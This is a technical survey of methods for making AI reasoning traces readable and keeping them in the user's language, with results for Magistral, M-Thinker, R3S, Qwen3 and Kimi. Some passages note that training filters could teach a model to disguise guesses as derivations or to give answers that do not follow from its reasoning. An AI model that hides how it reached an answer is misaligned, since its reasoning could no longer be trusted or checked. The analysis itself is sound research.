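Reasoning in the user's language may lower accuracy. On PolyMath's medium level, Magistral Small scored 53.6% in English, 31.2% in German and 17.9% in Spanish, and it nearly always reasoned in the language of the question. It scored 60.0% on the Arabic versions, where none of its traces were mainly in Arabic. The German and Spanish gaps are far larger than those Mistral reports for Magistral Medium on AIME. But Magistral Small also scored only 22.4% in Bengali, a language it rarely reasoned in. Mofakhami and colleagues took one response per problem in a 32,000-token window,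 while Mistral allowed 40,000 tokens on AIME, so some long traces may have been cut off.

### What the cold-start traces added

Mistral trained Magistral Medium without cold-start traces, as was done with R1-Zero, but the two models had different starting points. R1-Zero began as a pretrained model, while Magistral Medium began as Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which Mistral had already tuned to follow instructions. That model scored 86.8% on a test of following instructions before any reasoning training. It could presumably write orderly prose and obey a prompt about language from the start, which may be why even Magistral Medium's responses that mixed languages were coherent. Magistral Medium's rise from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 shows that a model can learn to reason well without example traces, but not that a purely pretrained model would do so readably.

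Magistral Small did have cold-start data. Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Small 3 Instruct on Magistral Medium's traces, then applied reinforcement learning. It also tested each step separately.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

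On AIME 2024, fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces worked as well as reinforcement learning, and combining the two added about 5 points. Mistral chose the fine-tuned checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which may have inflated that figure. On AIME 2025, a fairer test, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by almost 11 points. In science, however, the combination scored slightly lower than reinforcement learning alone.

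These gains come from the reasoning skill in the traces. Mistral kept traces with correct answers, left out short ones from early in Magistral Medium's training, and favoured problems that were hard for the model. It mentions further filtering without giving details, but doesn't mention rewriting the traces for human readers, which DeepSeek did. It also didn't compare how readable the three versions' traces were. The experiment shows that cold-start data can raise accuracy even when extensive reinforcement learning follows, but it provides no evidence that the data makes traces more readable.

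The fine-tuning made the model's responses much less varied, and Mistral loosened a limit in the algorithm to encourage exploration. Less variety could also weaken the language bonus, which has an effect only when some responses in a group pass the check and others fail. If the cold-start traces had taught the model to answer most Arabic questions in English, for example, few groups would contain an Arabic trace to reward.

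## M-Thinker: training a model to reason in the user's language

DeepSeek's language reward mainly had to keep a model in a language it already reasoned well in. The problem is harder when users want to read the reasoning in the language of their question, such as Thai or Korean, because rewarding correct answers pulls most small models towards English. M-Thinker is a training method meant to overcome this without losing accuracy. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University and Tencent's WeChat AI released it in October 2025, and an expanded version appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

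A control run in *Think Natively* shows how strong the pull towards English is. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces in five languages kept to the question's language in 14.1% of its responses. After GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone, that share fell to 0.0%, while accuracy rose from 54.9% to 65.9%.

### Changing the language of a finished model

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured what models lose when made to think in another language. They gave 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages, to six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models often did not think in the language they were told to use. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model nearly always wrote English when asked to think in French, and it wrote Chinese about 80% of the time when asked to think in Japanese about Japanese questions.

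The researchers then started each trace themselves with a sentence in the target language saying that the model would think in that language. The table gives percentages for the two largest models, first with the instruction alone and then with the opening sentence as well.

| Model and test | Traces in requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B, AIME | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
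| Distilled R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| Distilled R1 32B, school mathematics | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, school mathematics | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Both models lost about a third of their accuracy on competition problems and little or nothing on school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model lost about half its accuracy on AIME. But the averages appear to cover every pairing of question and trace language, including ones few users would want, such as a French question with a Swahili trace. The opening sentence also forces a model into text it hasn't learned to continue, the same problem as in the decoding experiments with English and Chinese.

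Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 R1 traces translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then produced nearly all of its traces in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy still fell on every test. Using 250 examples recovered very little of the lost accuracy. A small OpenAI model had translated the traces, so clumsy translations may account for some of the loss. The researchers suggested trying reinforcement learning next.

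### How M-Thinker trains a model

The M-Thinker team started with models that could already reason, including the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled versions of R1. The team translated English mathematics questions into Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then had an updated version of R1 answer 7,500 questions per language in the language of the question. It fine-tuned the models only on responses that were correct and in the right language, about 20,000 of the 37,500.

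Unlike DeepSeek's, this cold start is meant to make the model produce at least a few correct responses in each language, so that GRPO has something to reinforce. The paper does not describe rewriting the traces for human readers.

The team next had the fine-tuned model answer each remaining question eight times. The team kept a question only if some, but not all, of the responses were both correct and in the right language. The model also answered the English version of each question, and the team saved one of its correct English traces as a reference. The team then picked 3,000 of the kept questions per language for GRPO.

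After this training, the team repeated the selection with the improved model and trained it again. They also raised the length limit from 16,384 to 24,000 tokens for the second round, so any improvement could come from the higher limit as well as the extra training.

### The two rewards

The language-consistency reward is

R_lc = 0 if the trace and the answer are both in the question's language, and −1 otherwise

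A language detector has to find exactly one language in each, and it has to be the language of the question. The other new reward compares the trace with the model's own English reasoning:

R_cta = (key results in the English trace that also appear in the new trace) / (key results in the English trace)

Key results include equations, important intermediate values and the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 reads both traces and estimates the fraction. If the English trace has five key results and the Thai trace contains four of them, R_cta is 0.8. With R_acc equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

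R = −1 if the language or the format is wrong, and R_acc × (1 + R_cta) otherwise

A correct Thai response therefore scores between 1 and 2, a wrong Thai response scores 0, and a correct English response to a Thai question scores −1. Under Magistral's softer reward, the correct English response scores higher than the wrong Thai one. The difference is large when most of a group is in English, as in this hypothetical group of eight responses to a Thai question. The soft reward here is the M-Thinker team's version of Magistral's, which gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language.

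| Responses | M-Thinker reward | Advantage | Soft reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct, in English | −1 | −0.51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| One wrong, in Thai | 0 | 0.56 | 0.1 | −2.63 |
| One correct, in Thai | 1.8 | 2.48 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

Under the soft reward, training encourages all six English responses and strongly discourages the wrong Thai one. M-Thinker's reward instead discourages English responses and encourages Thai ones, even when their reasoning is wrong. This should make the model switch languages quickly, but it would also reinforce some bad reasoning.

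R_cta is unusual among the rewards in these recipes because it depends on the trace's content as well as its language. In a check of 30 samples per language, DeepSeek-V3's scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of human experts. But R_cta doesn't measure readability, since a muddled trace could contain all the right intermediate results. It could also penalize a good solution that uses a different method from the English trace. If the English trace uses algebra and the Thai trace uses geometry, few of their intermediate results may match.

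### What M-Thinker achieved

The main test was MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. Accuracy alone is misleading because a model that ignores the user's language and reasons in English still gets full credit for correct answers. *ExpLang* (2026) points out the same problem in tests where models have to think in another language, and adds a score that counts every trace in the wrong language as an error. The last column below scores MMATH the same way. All figures are percentages, averaged over the five training languages.

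| Model and training | In the question's language | Correct in any language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B:** starting model | 6.0 | 34.8 | 3.9 |
| Cold start only | 23.7 | 19.2 | 7.4 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft language reward | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.5 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| **7B:** starting model | 8.3 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
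| Cold start only | 14.1 | 54.9 | 10.7 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Soft language reward | 76.0 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 98.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |

The soft reward's 76.0% for the larger model averages very uneven results: the model kept to the question's language in more than 90% of responses to Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai questions, but in none of its responses to Korean ones. After the cold start, it had used Korean consistently only 0.6% of the time, so there were almost no consistent responses for a small bonus to reinforce. In the other four languages, M-Thinker's lead after one round was only 3 to 7 points on the combined measure.

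Most of M-Thinker's advantage comes from the strict language rule. Without R_cta, one round of training still gave combined scores of 31.7% for the smaller model and 55.5% for the larger one, which are 3.7 and 1.5 points lower than with it. The team also tried an equally large language penalty that a correct answer could cancel out. The smaller model then stayed in the question's language only 39.3% of the time, so the size of the penalty alone doesn't explain M-Thinker's result.

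The cold start made little difference to the smaller model, which still reached 99.2% consistency without it and lost only 2 points on its combined score. The cold-start fine-tuning was also very light, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Qi and colleagues got far more consistent traces from 100 examples, so fine-tuning can change a model's language more than the cold-start rows in the table suggest.

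The strict rule also depends on the language detector. Human reviewers checked 20 responses per language from the final models, in all ten MMATH languages. They found language switching in 29% of the smaller model's responses and 7% of the larger one's. For Thai, the rates were 55% and 25%, although the detector had rated 99.9% of the smaller model's Thai responses on MMATH as consistent. *Think Natively* calls the switching minor, but Thai readers of the smaller model's traces might disagree.

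On PolyMath, which gives harder problems more weight, the larger model's accuracy in the five training languages rose from 31.3% to 36.7% after two rounds of training, and the share of responses that were both language-consistent and correct rose from 3.5% to 36.3%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 20.7%, and its combined score from 1.4% to 20.6%. The October preprint reported much lower accuracy figures, with a rise from 16.1% to 18.8% for the larger model. Neither version reports PolyMath scores for the model rewarded only for accuracy, so these results can't be used to measure how much rewarding consistency reduced accuracy.

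### Has M-Thinker overcome the trade-off?

The preprint of *Think Natively* says that the method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between language consistency and accuracy, while the ACL version says only that the method "mitigates" the trade-off. Both versions base their claims on the trained models getting more answers right in the user's language than the starting models got right in any language. For the larger model, the figures are 63.3% and 58.6%.

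But the starting model had none of M-Thinker's reinforcement learning. The model rewarded only for accuracy is a better comparison, since it had the same cold start and the same questions as M-Thinker's first round. It was more accurate than M-Thinker by 8.7 points in the larger size and 14.4 points in the smaller one. The second round narrowed the gap to 2.3 and 7.3 points, but the team gave only M-Thinker a second round.

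The ACL version adds a test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger model that already had extensive reasoning training. M-Thinker raised the model's language consistency in the training languages from 0% to 99.7%, but its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.6%. The team suggests that the model had learned to translate questions into English and reason in English, and that the new training disrupted this process.

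For this model, a prompt did nearly as well as the training. The team opened each trace by restating the question in the user's language and saying that the model would think in that language. With this prompt and no training, 68.8% of responses were correct and reasoned in the user's language, compared with 71.2% for M-Thinker. It is fairer to say that the training mitigates the language mismatch than that it solves it.

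### R3S: separating misreading from bad reasoning

A model can fail a Korean question because it misread the Korean or because it reasons badly in Korean, and a reward for the final answer is the same in both cases. *R3S*, a method that Liu, Wang and colleagues first posted in February 2026, trains the two skills separately. The model translates English problems that it can already solve, then tries to solve each translation while reasoning in English. If at least one of six attempts succeeds, the translation earns a reward. This catches errors that standard translation scores can miss, such as a Korean version that turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral" and so removed a condition needed for the solution.

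The model then answers the translated questions that passed, reasoning in the target language. If all its attempts at a question fail, it tries again with roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint. With the hint, it answered about 70–80% of the failed questions correctly at least once. A response earns a reward of 0 if it is in the wrong language, even if it is correct, or if it repeats itself excessively.

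Of the three base models, only DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a cold start, because it was much worse than the two Qwen3 models at writing in the target languages. It was worse even though, by default, it answered in the question's language 19.3% of the time and the Qwen3 models never did.

Liu and colleagues also reran M-Thinker and the soft reward on their own data. The table gives percentages on MMATH, averaged over the same five languages. The first row is accuracy regardless of the response's language, and the other rows count a response only if it was also in the question's language.

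| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy only | 41.9 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 15.6 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Soft language reward | 24.1 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
| M-Thinker | 29.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 |
| R3S | 36.1 | 47.4 | 63.7 |

On the Qwen3 models, the soft reward and M-Thinker performed almost equally well, and both kept 99.9% of responses in the right language. On the DeepSeek model, the soft reward again failed completely for Korean. The strict rule seems most useful when a model rarely writes usable text in the target language.

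Fine-tuning alone gave all three models at least 97.9% language consistency but poor accuracy. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model which language to use, but reinforcement learning does more to teach it to solve problems in that language.

R3S comes much closer than M-Thinker to removing the trade-off. It matches the accuracy-only model on both Qwen3 models and falls 5.8 points short on the DeepSeek one. However, unlike the accuracy-only model, R3S also trains on translation and on English problems. R3S still scores higher when the questions are in English, by 5 points on Qwen3-4B and 16 on the DeepSeek model.

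In the reruns, training for language consistency also made many traces worse to read, at least for a small model on hard problems. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained for accuracy alone, 3.8% of its responses to AIME problems were badly repetitive, meaning that they repeated a run of 20 tokens or kept repeating a long line. The rate was 30.7% with the soft language reward and 44.4% with M-Thinker. Almost every response was still in the right language, so a language score can't detect this problem. R3S, which withholds the reward from repetitive responses, had a rate of 9.8%.

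### Other tasks and larger models

Later work in 2026 found a smaller performance loss from reasoning in languages other than English. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine base models in 11 languages and found only a small gap when it rewarded such reasoning. But some combinations of model and language did much worse on other languages or tasks. Similarly, in the R3S reruns, Qwen3-4B's score for correct responses in English fell from 51.4% to 25.2% on English questions after M-Thinker training, which had used no English questions.

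Mofakhami and colleagues trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, to reason in the user's language and compared it with a version that reasons in English. It scored at most 2 to 3 points lower than the English version on five of six tasks, but on PolyMath it scored 11.1% against the English version's 18.6%. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker, which scored 32.6% on PolyMath but only 30 on MIST, a test of open-ended writing, where their own model scored 85.8. They attribute M-Thinker's low MIST score to its narrow training on mathematics. But its starting model already specialized in mathematics, so it may have been weak at writing before M-Thinker's training.

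Mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy models lose in other subjects when they reason in the user's language. Equations look the same in every language, which should make switching easier, but models have probably seen most of their competition mathematics in English. Differences between test sets can also look like an effect of language. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model appeared to lose 17.5 points by thinking in Greek, until the researchers found that the English test set had easier questions.

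M-Thinker and R3S trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models could lose either less accuracy or more. Qi and colleagues found that bigger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, and R3S did best on its largest model. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost accuracy under M-Thinker, which the M-Thinker team attributes to the model's already well-practised way of reasoning in English. A frontier model may have an even more developed one.

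Size alone doesn't make a model use the user's language. The updated R1 that supplied M-Thinker's cold-start data is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker. The preprint of *Think Natively* reports that the updated R1 was more accurate on MMATH, at 72.0% against 63.7%, but kept to the question's language in only 50.4% of its responses. Training a model of that size with and without a strict language reward would show how much of this accuracy lead depends on being free to reason in English.

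## Qwen and Kimi: what their training reports say about readable reasoning

The Qwen3 models in the R3S experiments never answered in the language of the question until researchers trained them to. Yet Alibaba, which released Qwen3 in May 2025, had filtered its cold-start data to remove traces that mixed languages. A filter that checks only for switches between languages would pass a trace written entirely in English, even if the question was in Thai. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also began its reasoning training with selected traces, but its reward for shorter responses could affect readability too.

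### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining. Only the flagship models, which have up to 235 billion parameters, went through all four.

| Stage | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Cold start | Supervised fine-tuning on filtered reasoning traces |
| Reasoning reinforcement learning | GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers |
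| Thinking mode fusion | Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning traces and direct answers |
| General reinforcement learning | Rewards for more than 20 kinds of task |

The third stage lets users choose between a model that reasons first and one that answers immediately. Alibaba trained the smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, to imitate the flagships instead.

### Building the cold-start set

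Alibaba collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It used an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to find and remove questions that would be hard to check, such as those with several parts. It also removed every question that this model could answer correctly without reasoning, so that Qwen3 wouldn't learn to rely on superficial guesses. DeepSeek, by contrast, had added simple sums with very short traces. Qwen3 needed these less, because users can switch off its reasoning for easy questions.

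QwQ-32B, Alibaba's previous reasoning model, then wrote several responses to each remaining question. Where it kept failing, human annotators assessed the accuracy of the responses. Where at least one response was correct, Alibaba removed any that

- gave a wrong final answer;
- contained substantial repetition;
- clearly guessed without adequate reasoning;
- had a summary that was inconsistent with the trace;
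- mixed languages inappropriately or shifted in style;
- looked too similar to questions that Alibaba was holding back for validation.

The check for mismatched summaries also helps keep a model's answers tied to its reasoning. Suppose a trace ends with 36 but the summary gives the correct answer, 48, without explanation. An answer check alone would accept this response, and a model trained on it would learn that its answer needn't follow from its reasoning. DeepSeek dealt with the same risk by having DeepSeek-V3 write each summary from the finished trace. Neither method rules out post-hoc rationalization, though, since an invented argument can agree with its summary.

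The guesswork filter could even train a model to disguise its guesses. It removes traces with explicit guesses, but it may miss the same guesses when they are written as derivations. The remaining training data would then contain few explicit guesses and perhaps many disguised ones. Alibaba doesn't report how often its filter missed disguised guesses, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Alibaba doesn't define "inappropriate" language mixing. It might accept an English technical term in a Chinese trace but not a paragraph of English. Alibaba also doesn't report whether a program, a model or a person judged the mixing, or how many responses failed.

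The losses may have been large for Chinese questions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of the model that wrote the traces, switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese MATH500 problems. If the later version switched at the same rate and wrote eight responses to each question, and Alibaba removed every response with a switch, about 13% of questions would lose all their responses (0.774^8 ≈ 0.13). On harder questions, where perhaps 95% of responses contained a switch, about 66% would. The report doesn't give the number of responses per question, so eight is an assumption, and both figures would be lower if the filter allowed some mixing.

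The report describes selecting the seed traces but not rewriting them, so they are what QwQ-32B wrote while solving the problems, whereas people and a second model reworded R1's. QwQ-32B's traces are therefore a better record of how the model reached its answers, but they keep whatever habits the selection didn't remove.

### Why the set was small

Alibaba wanted the cold start to teach basic reasoning patterns without putting much weight on immediate performance. It therefore used a selected subset of the filtered data and preferred to keep the number of examples and training steps low. According to the report, this avoids limiting the model's potential and leaves more flexibility for reinforcement learning.

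The argument makes sense under GRPO, which learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. A model that has imitated one kind of trace for a long time may produce similar attempts, leaving little to compare. Magistral Small lost variety in this way.

A small set is probably enough to establish a language and a layout, since 100 translated traces changed the language of a 7-billion-parameter model in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Its effects may also be easier for later training to undo. Alibaba doesn't report the size of its set or a comparison with a larger one, so its preference for a small set is an informed judgment rather than a measured result.

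Another of its experiments gives some idea of how much a model's starting point determines the results of reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from the flagships' responses solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%, and at 83.3% on AIME 2025. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but apparently didn't learn to solve new ones.

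If that is typical, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens kinds of trace the model already writes, and the seed traces have a lasting effect on its style. But 90.0% is 27 of 30 problems, so there was little room for improvement. Much longer training can also make rare habits common, as when R1-Zero began using the word "wait" much more often late in training.

### A short run of reinforcement learning

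For the reasoning stage, Alibaba chose problems that were not used in the cold start, covered many subjects, and were as hard as possible while still learnable for the model. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps, a gain of about four and a half problems out of 30. Alibaba averages its AIME scores over 64 attempts at each problem, so luck on individual attempts explains little of the gain.

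Qwen3's traces had much less time to drift in 170 training steps than R1-Zero's had in 10,400. The step counts are not directly comparable, because Alibaba used large batches and also trained on responses from slightly older versions of the model. Language mixing can still develop in a short run, and it spread to most of the small Tina model's responses within 400 steps. The report includes no comparable measurement for Qwen3.

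Alibaba also kept the model's entropy level or steadily rising, which kept it trying different approaches. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When it is higher, the model samples unlikely tokens more often, and these can include stray words from another language. DeepSeek later dealt with such words in V3.2 by excluding the least likely tokens during training.

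Alibaba similarly limited which tokens could be sampled in its benchmark tests with reasoning. It sampled from at most the 20 most likely tokens, with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6. These settings would keep many stray words out of the traces even if the model had come to assign them higher probabilities. A test for such a change would have to sample without these limits or examine the probabilities directly.

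### Later stages and rewards

The Qwen3 report names no language-consistency reward in any of the model's four training stages. In the reasoning stage, the reward comes from checking answers. The general stage covers following instructions, using the right tags, matching human preferences, using tools and various specialized tasks. Its scores come from fixed rules, from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compares responses with a reference answer, and from a reward model trained on human preferences.

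A rule about language would fit easily among these, and the reward model probably learned to penalize mixed languages if the people whose preferences it was trained on disliked them. The report doesn't list all the tasks or specify whether the reward model scores the trace as well as the answer, so Alibaba may have rewarded language consistency without mentioning it.

The fusion stage gave Alibaba another chance to remove unreadable traces. Alibaba had the model from the reasoning stage answer the cold-start questions again and kept a selection of its responses, but the report doesn't specify the checks. If Alibaba reapplied the original filters, it cleaned the data a second time, as DeepSeek did with Dev2's output. Fine-tuning would have copied any drift from the reasoning stage if Alibaba checked only the answers.

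Qwen3-32B's scores, in percent, changed as follows over the last three stages.

| Test | Reasoning stage | Fusion stage | General stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |

The model became much better at following instructions and slightly worse at competition mathematics and programming. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and says it accepted this trade-off for versatility. These stages changed much more than readability, so the loss can't be attributed to readability. Measuring how the cold-start filters affected performance would require a second model trained on unfiltered traces, and Alibaba doesn't report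 training one.

The largest Qwen3 model scored 80.8% on AIME problems in 55 languages, compared with 73.5% for R1, but the score doesn't take into account the language of the reasoning trace.

Fusion also let users cap the length of a trace. When the model reaches the user's limit, the software stops its reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Alibaba found that the model could answer from partial reasoning without being specifically trained to. But a trace cut short this way may be missing the step that decided the answer, even if the rest is clear.

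### Kimi's warm-up traces and length reward

Moonshot's k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025, also started with a small set of example traces. Moonshot prompted a model to write long solutions to text and image problems and kept those with verified answers. It wanted the traces to include planning, checks of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives. Moonshot fine-tuned k1.5 lightly on these traces, as the Qwen team did with Qwen3, and then applied reinforcement learning.

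During reinforcement learning, k1.5's responses grew much longer, so Moonshot added a reward based on length. For each response i in a group, it calculated

λ_i = 0.5 − (length_i − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ_i. A wrong one receives λ_i only if λ_i is negative, and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for being short. Three correct responses of 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These values are then multiplied by a weight that sets how much length counts relative to correctness. Moonshot trained without the length reward at first because it could slow early learning.

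The reward should discourage circular repetition, one of the most common faults in traces that look readable. But it also favours leaving out explanations that a reader needs and the model doesn't. The pressure to shorten doesn't fade as traces get shorter, because the formula compares responses only with each other. If the three lengths were 4,000, 4,050 and 4,100 tokens, the rewards would not change, and dropping a few connecting words could move a response from the bottom of the range to the top.

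### From K2 to K3

Moonshot's next major model, K2, answered without an extended trace. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning, with real and simulated environments, that combined checkable rewards with the model's own assessment of its responses against a written rubric. A rubric can reward clear writing, but K2 had no separate reasoning trace to grade, so the rubric would have shaped its answers. *Kimi K2* reports a score of 49.5% on AIME 2025, a strong result for a model without an extended trace.

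Moonshot brought back long reasoning with K2 Thinking in November 2025 and added images in K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes "zero-vision SFT", supervised fine-tuning on text alone, which was followed by reinforcement learning on both text and images. The text examples would therefore also have set the initial style for reasoning about images, although the model had seen no examples of such reasoning at that stage.

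Moonshot released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that reinforcement learning covered general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to study notes on the report (Diogenes, *Kimi K3*), Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine specialists, each for one combination of subject area and effort level, and finally combined them into a single model through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used the same method for V4.

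With this design, K3's traces could be more readable at some effort levels than at others. Training a specialist for low effort is more likely to produce shorthand, and the final model learns to imitate that specialist when the user selects low effort. Results for K3 at maximum effort, the default at launch, would not show whether this happens.

The launch announcement from Kimi (2026) does not discuss the language or readability of K3's traces. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot had not disclosed the training data or methods at launch.

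### Comparing the two families

| | Qwen3 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Where training shapes readability | Filters on the cold-start data, and possibly the later fine-tuning and general rewards | In k1.5, the choice of warm-up traces and the length reward. The K3 announcement doesn't discuss it |
| Who wrote the seed traces | QwQ-32B | For k1.5, a model that Moonshot prompted. The K3 announcement names no source |
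| Accuracy cost of readability | Not reported. Later stages lowered some scores for other suspected reasons | Not reported in the K3 announcement |
| Measurement of readability | None among the benchmarks | None among the benchmarks in the K3 announcement |

Qwen3's filters cover the widest range of faults, but Alibaba applied them before the training that might cause drift. K1.5's length reward was applied during that stage, when it could counter repetition, but it did not measure whether a shorter trace was clearer.

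Both families have also released newer models since 2025, and Alibaba may have changed its filters or rewards. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (November 2026) tested Qwen3.8 Max and K3 on 30 AIME problems, of which Qwen3.8 Max solved 29 and K3 solved 28. With scores this high, AIME can't show a modest loss of accuracy from any method of making reasoning more readable, so a new experiment would need harder problems.

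### How seed traces pass on style and faults

Supervised fine-tuning gives the step that solves a problem no more weight than a habitual "let me double-check". Qwen3's flagship models could therefore learn from QwQ-32B's traces how to open a solution, how large a step to take and when to stop, along with the mathematics. If those traces are clear, this is an efficient way to teach clarity, but the models are also trained on any faults that the filters miss.

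Some faults are easy to miss. A trace can contain the same check of a sum four times in different words, and a simple program may not detect the repetition. A trace can also leave out a difficult step and still reach the right answer.

Even a fairly good filter may leave enough bad traces for reinforcement learning to amplify their faults. Suppose 10% of the original traces skip an essential step, and the filter removes 80% of those and no others. About 2.2% of the remaining traces then have the fault. If the fine-tuned model reproduces it at the same rate, the chance that at least one response in a group of 16 skips a step is about 30%. GRPO will reinforce that response if it is correct and others in the group are wrong, so the fault may become more common than it was in the seed data.

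Alibaba's smaller models are one more step removed from QwQ-32B. They first imitated responses from the flagships, then learned from Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model through on-policy distillation. A verbal habit could therefore pass from QwQ-32B to a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even though Alibaba never chose to teach it.

Developers have a strong incentive to train small models this way. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, on-policy distillation raised the AIME 2024 score to 74.4%, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning, and used 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. Screening the teacher's traces carefully is therefore worth more than screening any one student's, since every student may inherit any flaws that remain.

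Traces can also come from another company's model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3 may have learned from the outputs of stronger models, because it did much worse in independent tests of mathematics and cybersecurity than its benchmark scores would imply. This is weak evidence, since K3 may have had less training in those areas. If K3 did learn from other models, and the outputs were polished answers or summaries, they would have taught it to write readable traces without showing it how the original models had reasoned.

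K3 also depends on earlier traces within a single session. Moonshot trained it with its past reasoning in context, and warns that its output may become "highly unstable" if the software drops that history or if a user switches to K3 from another model midway. The instability could come from missing information or from a reliance on K3's own way of writing. Paraphrasing K3's earlier traces during a session would help to show which. If its work stayed equally good, K3 would need the content of those traces but not their exact wording.

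## Can people and weaker models follow the traces?

The reports on R1, Magistral and Qwen3 give many accuracy scores but no test of whether a reader can follow the reasoning. Other researchers have tried to test this, occasionally with human readers but more often with a language model as the judge.

A language score can't replace such a test. DeepSeek's formula gives a perfect 1.0 to o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", but gives 0.95 to a clear 20-word English sentence that uses one Chinese term. If two correct responses differed only in this way, R1's reward would be higher for the nonsense.

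A score for the whole trace also doesn't show where the foreign words fall. A Greek trace of 1,000 words, 50 of them English, scores 0.95 whether the English words are technical terms scattered through the text or a single passage containing the decisive step. In the second case, someone who reads only Greek can't follow the argument. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* addresses this by labelling the language of every sentence by hand in about 150 traces for each version of the model. The labels show when a trace switches language partway through, but not whether the Greek sentences make sense.

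### Jose's study of 14 models

Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested more directly whether traces make sense. (Under the name Jozdien, he also suggested that senseless words might give a model extra rounds of computation.) For R1, he took the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. R1 answered each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read.

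R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78. These three models often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into a trace, then wrote a coherent final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible than these three, and smaller models distilled from R1 scored about 3.3. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way.

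R1's score matters most here because R1 had both fixes. It was only 0.29 points better than R1-Zero's, while the standard deviation among R1's traces was 2.13. If we take these scores at face value, the cold-start data, the second round of filtered fine-tuning and the language reward together made almost no difference.

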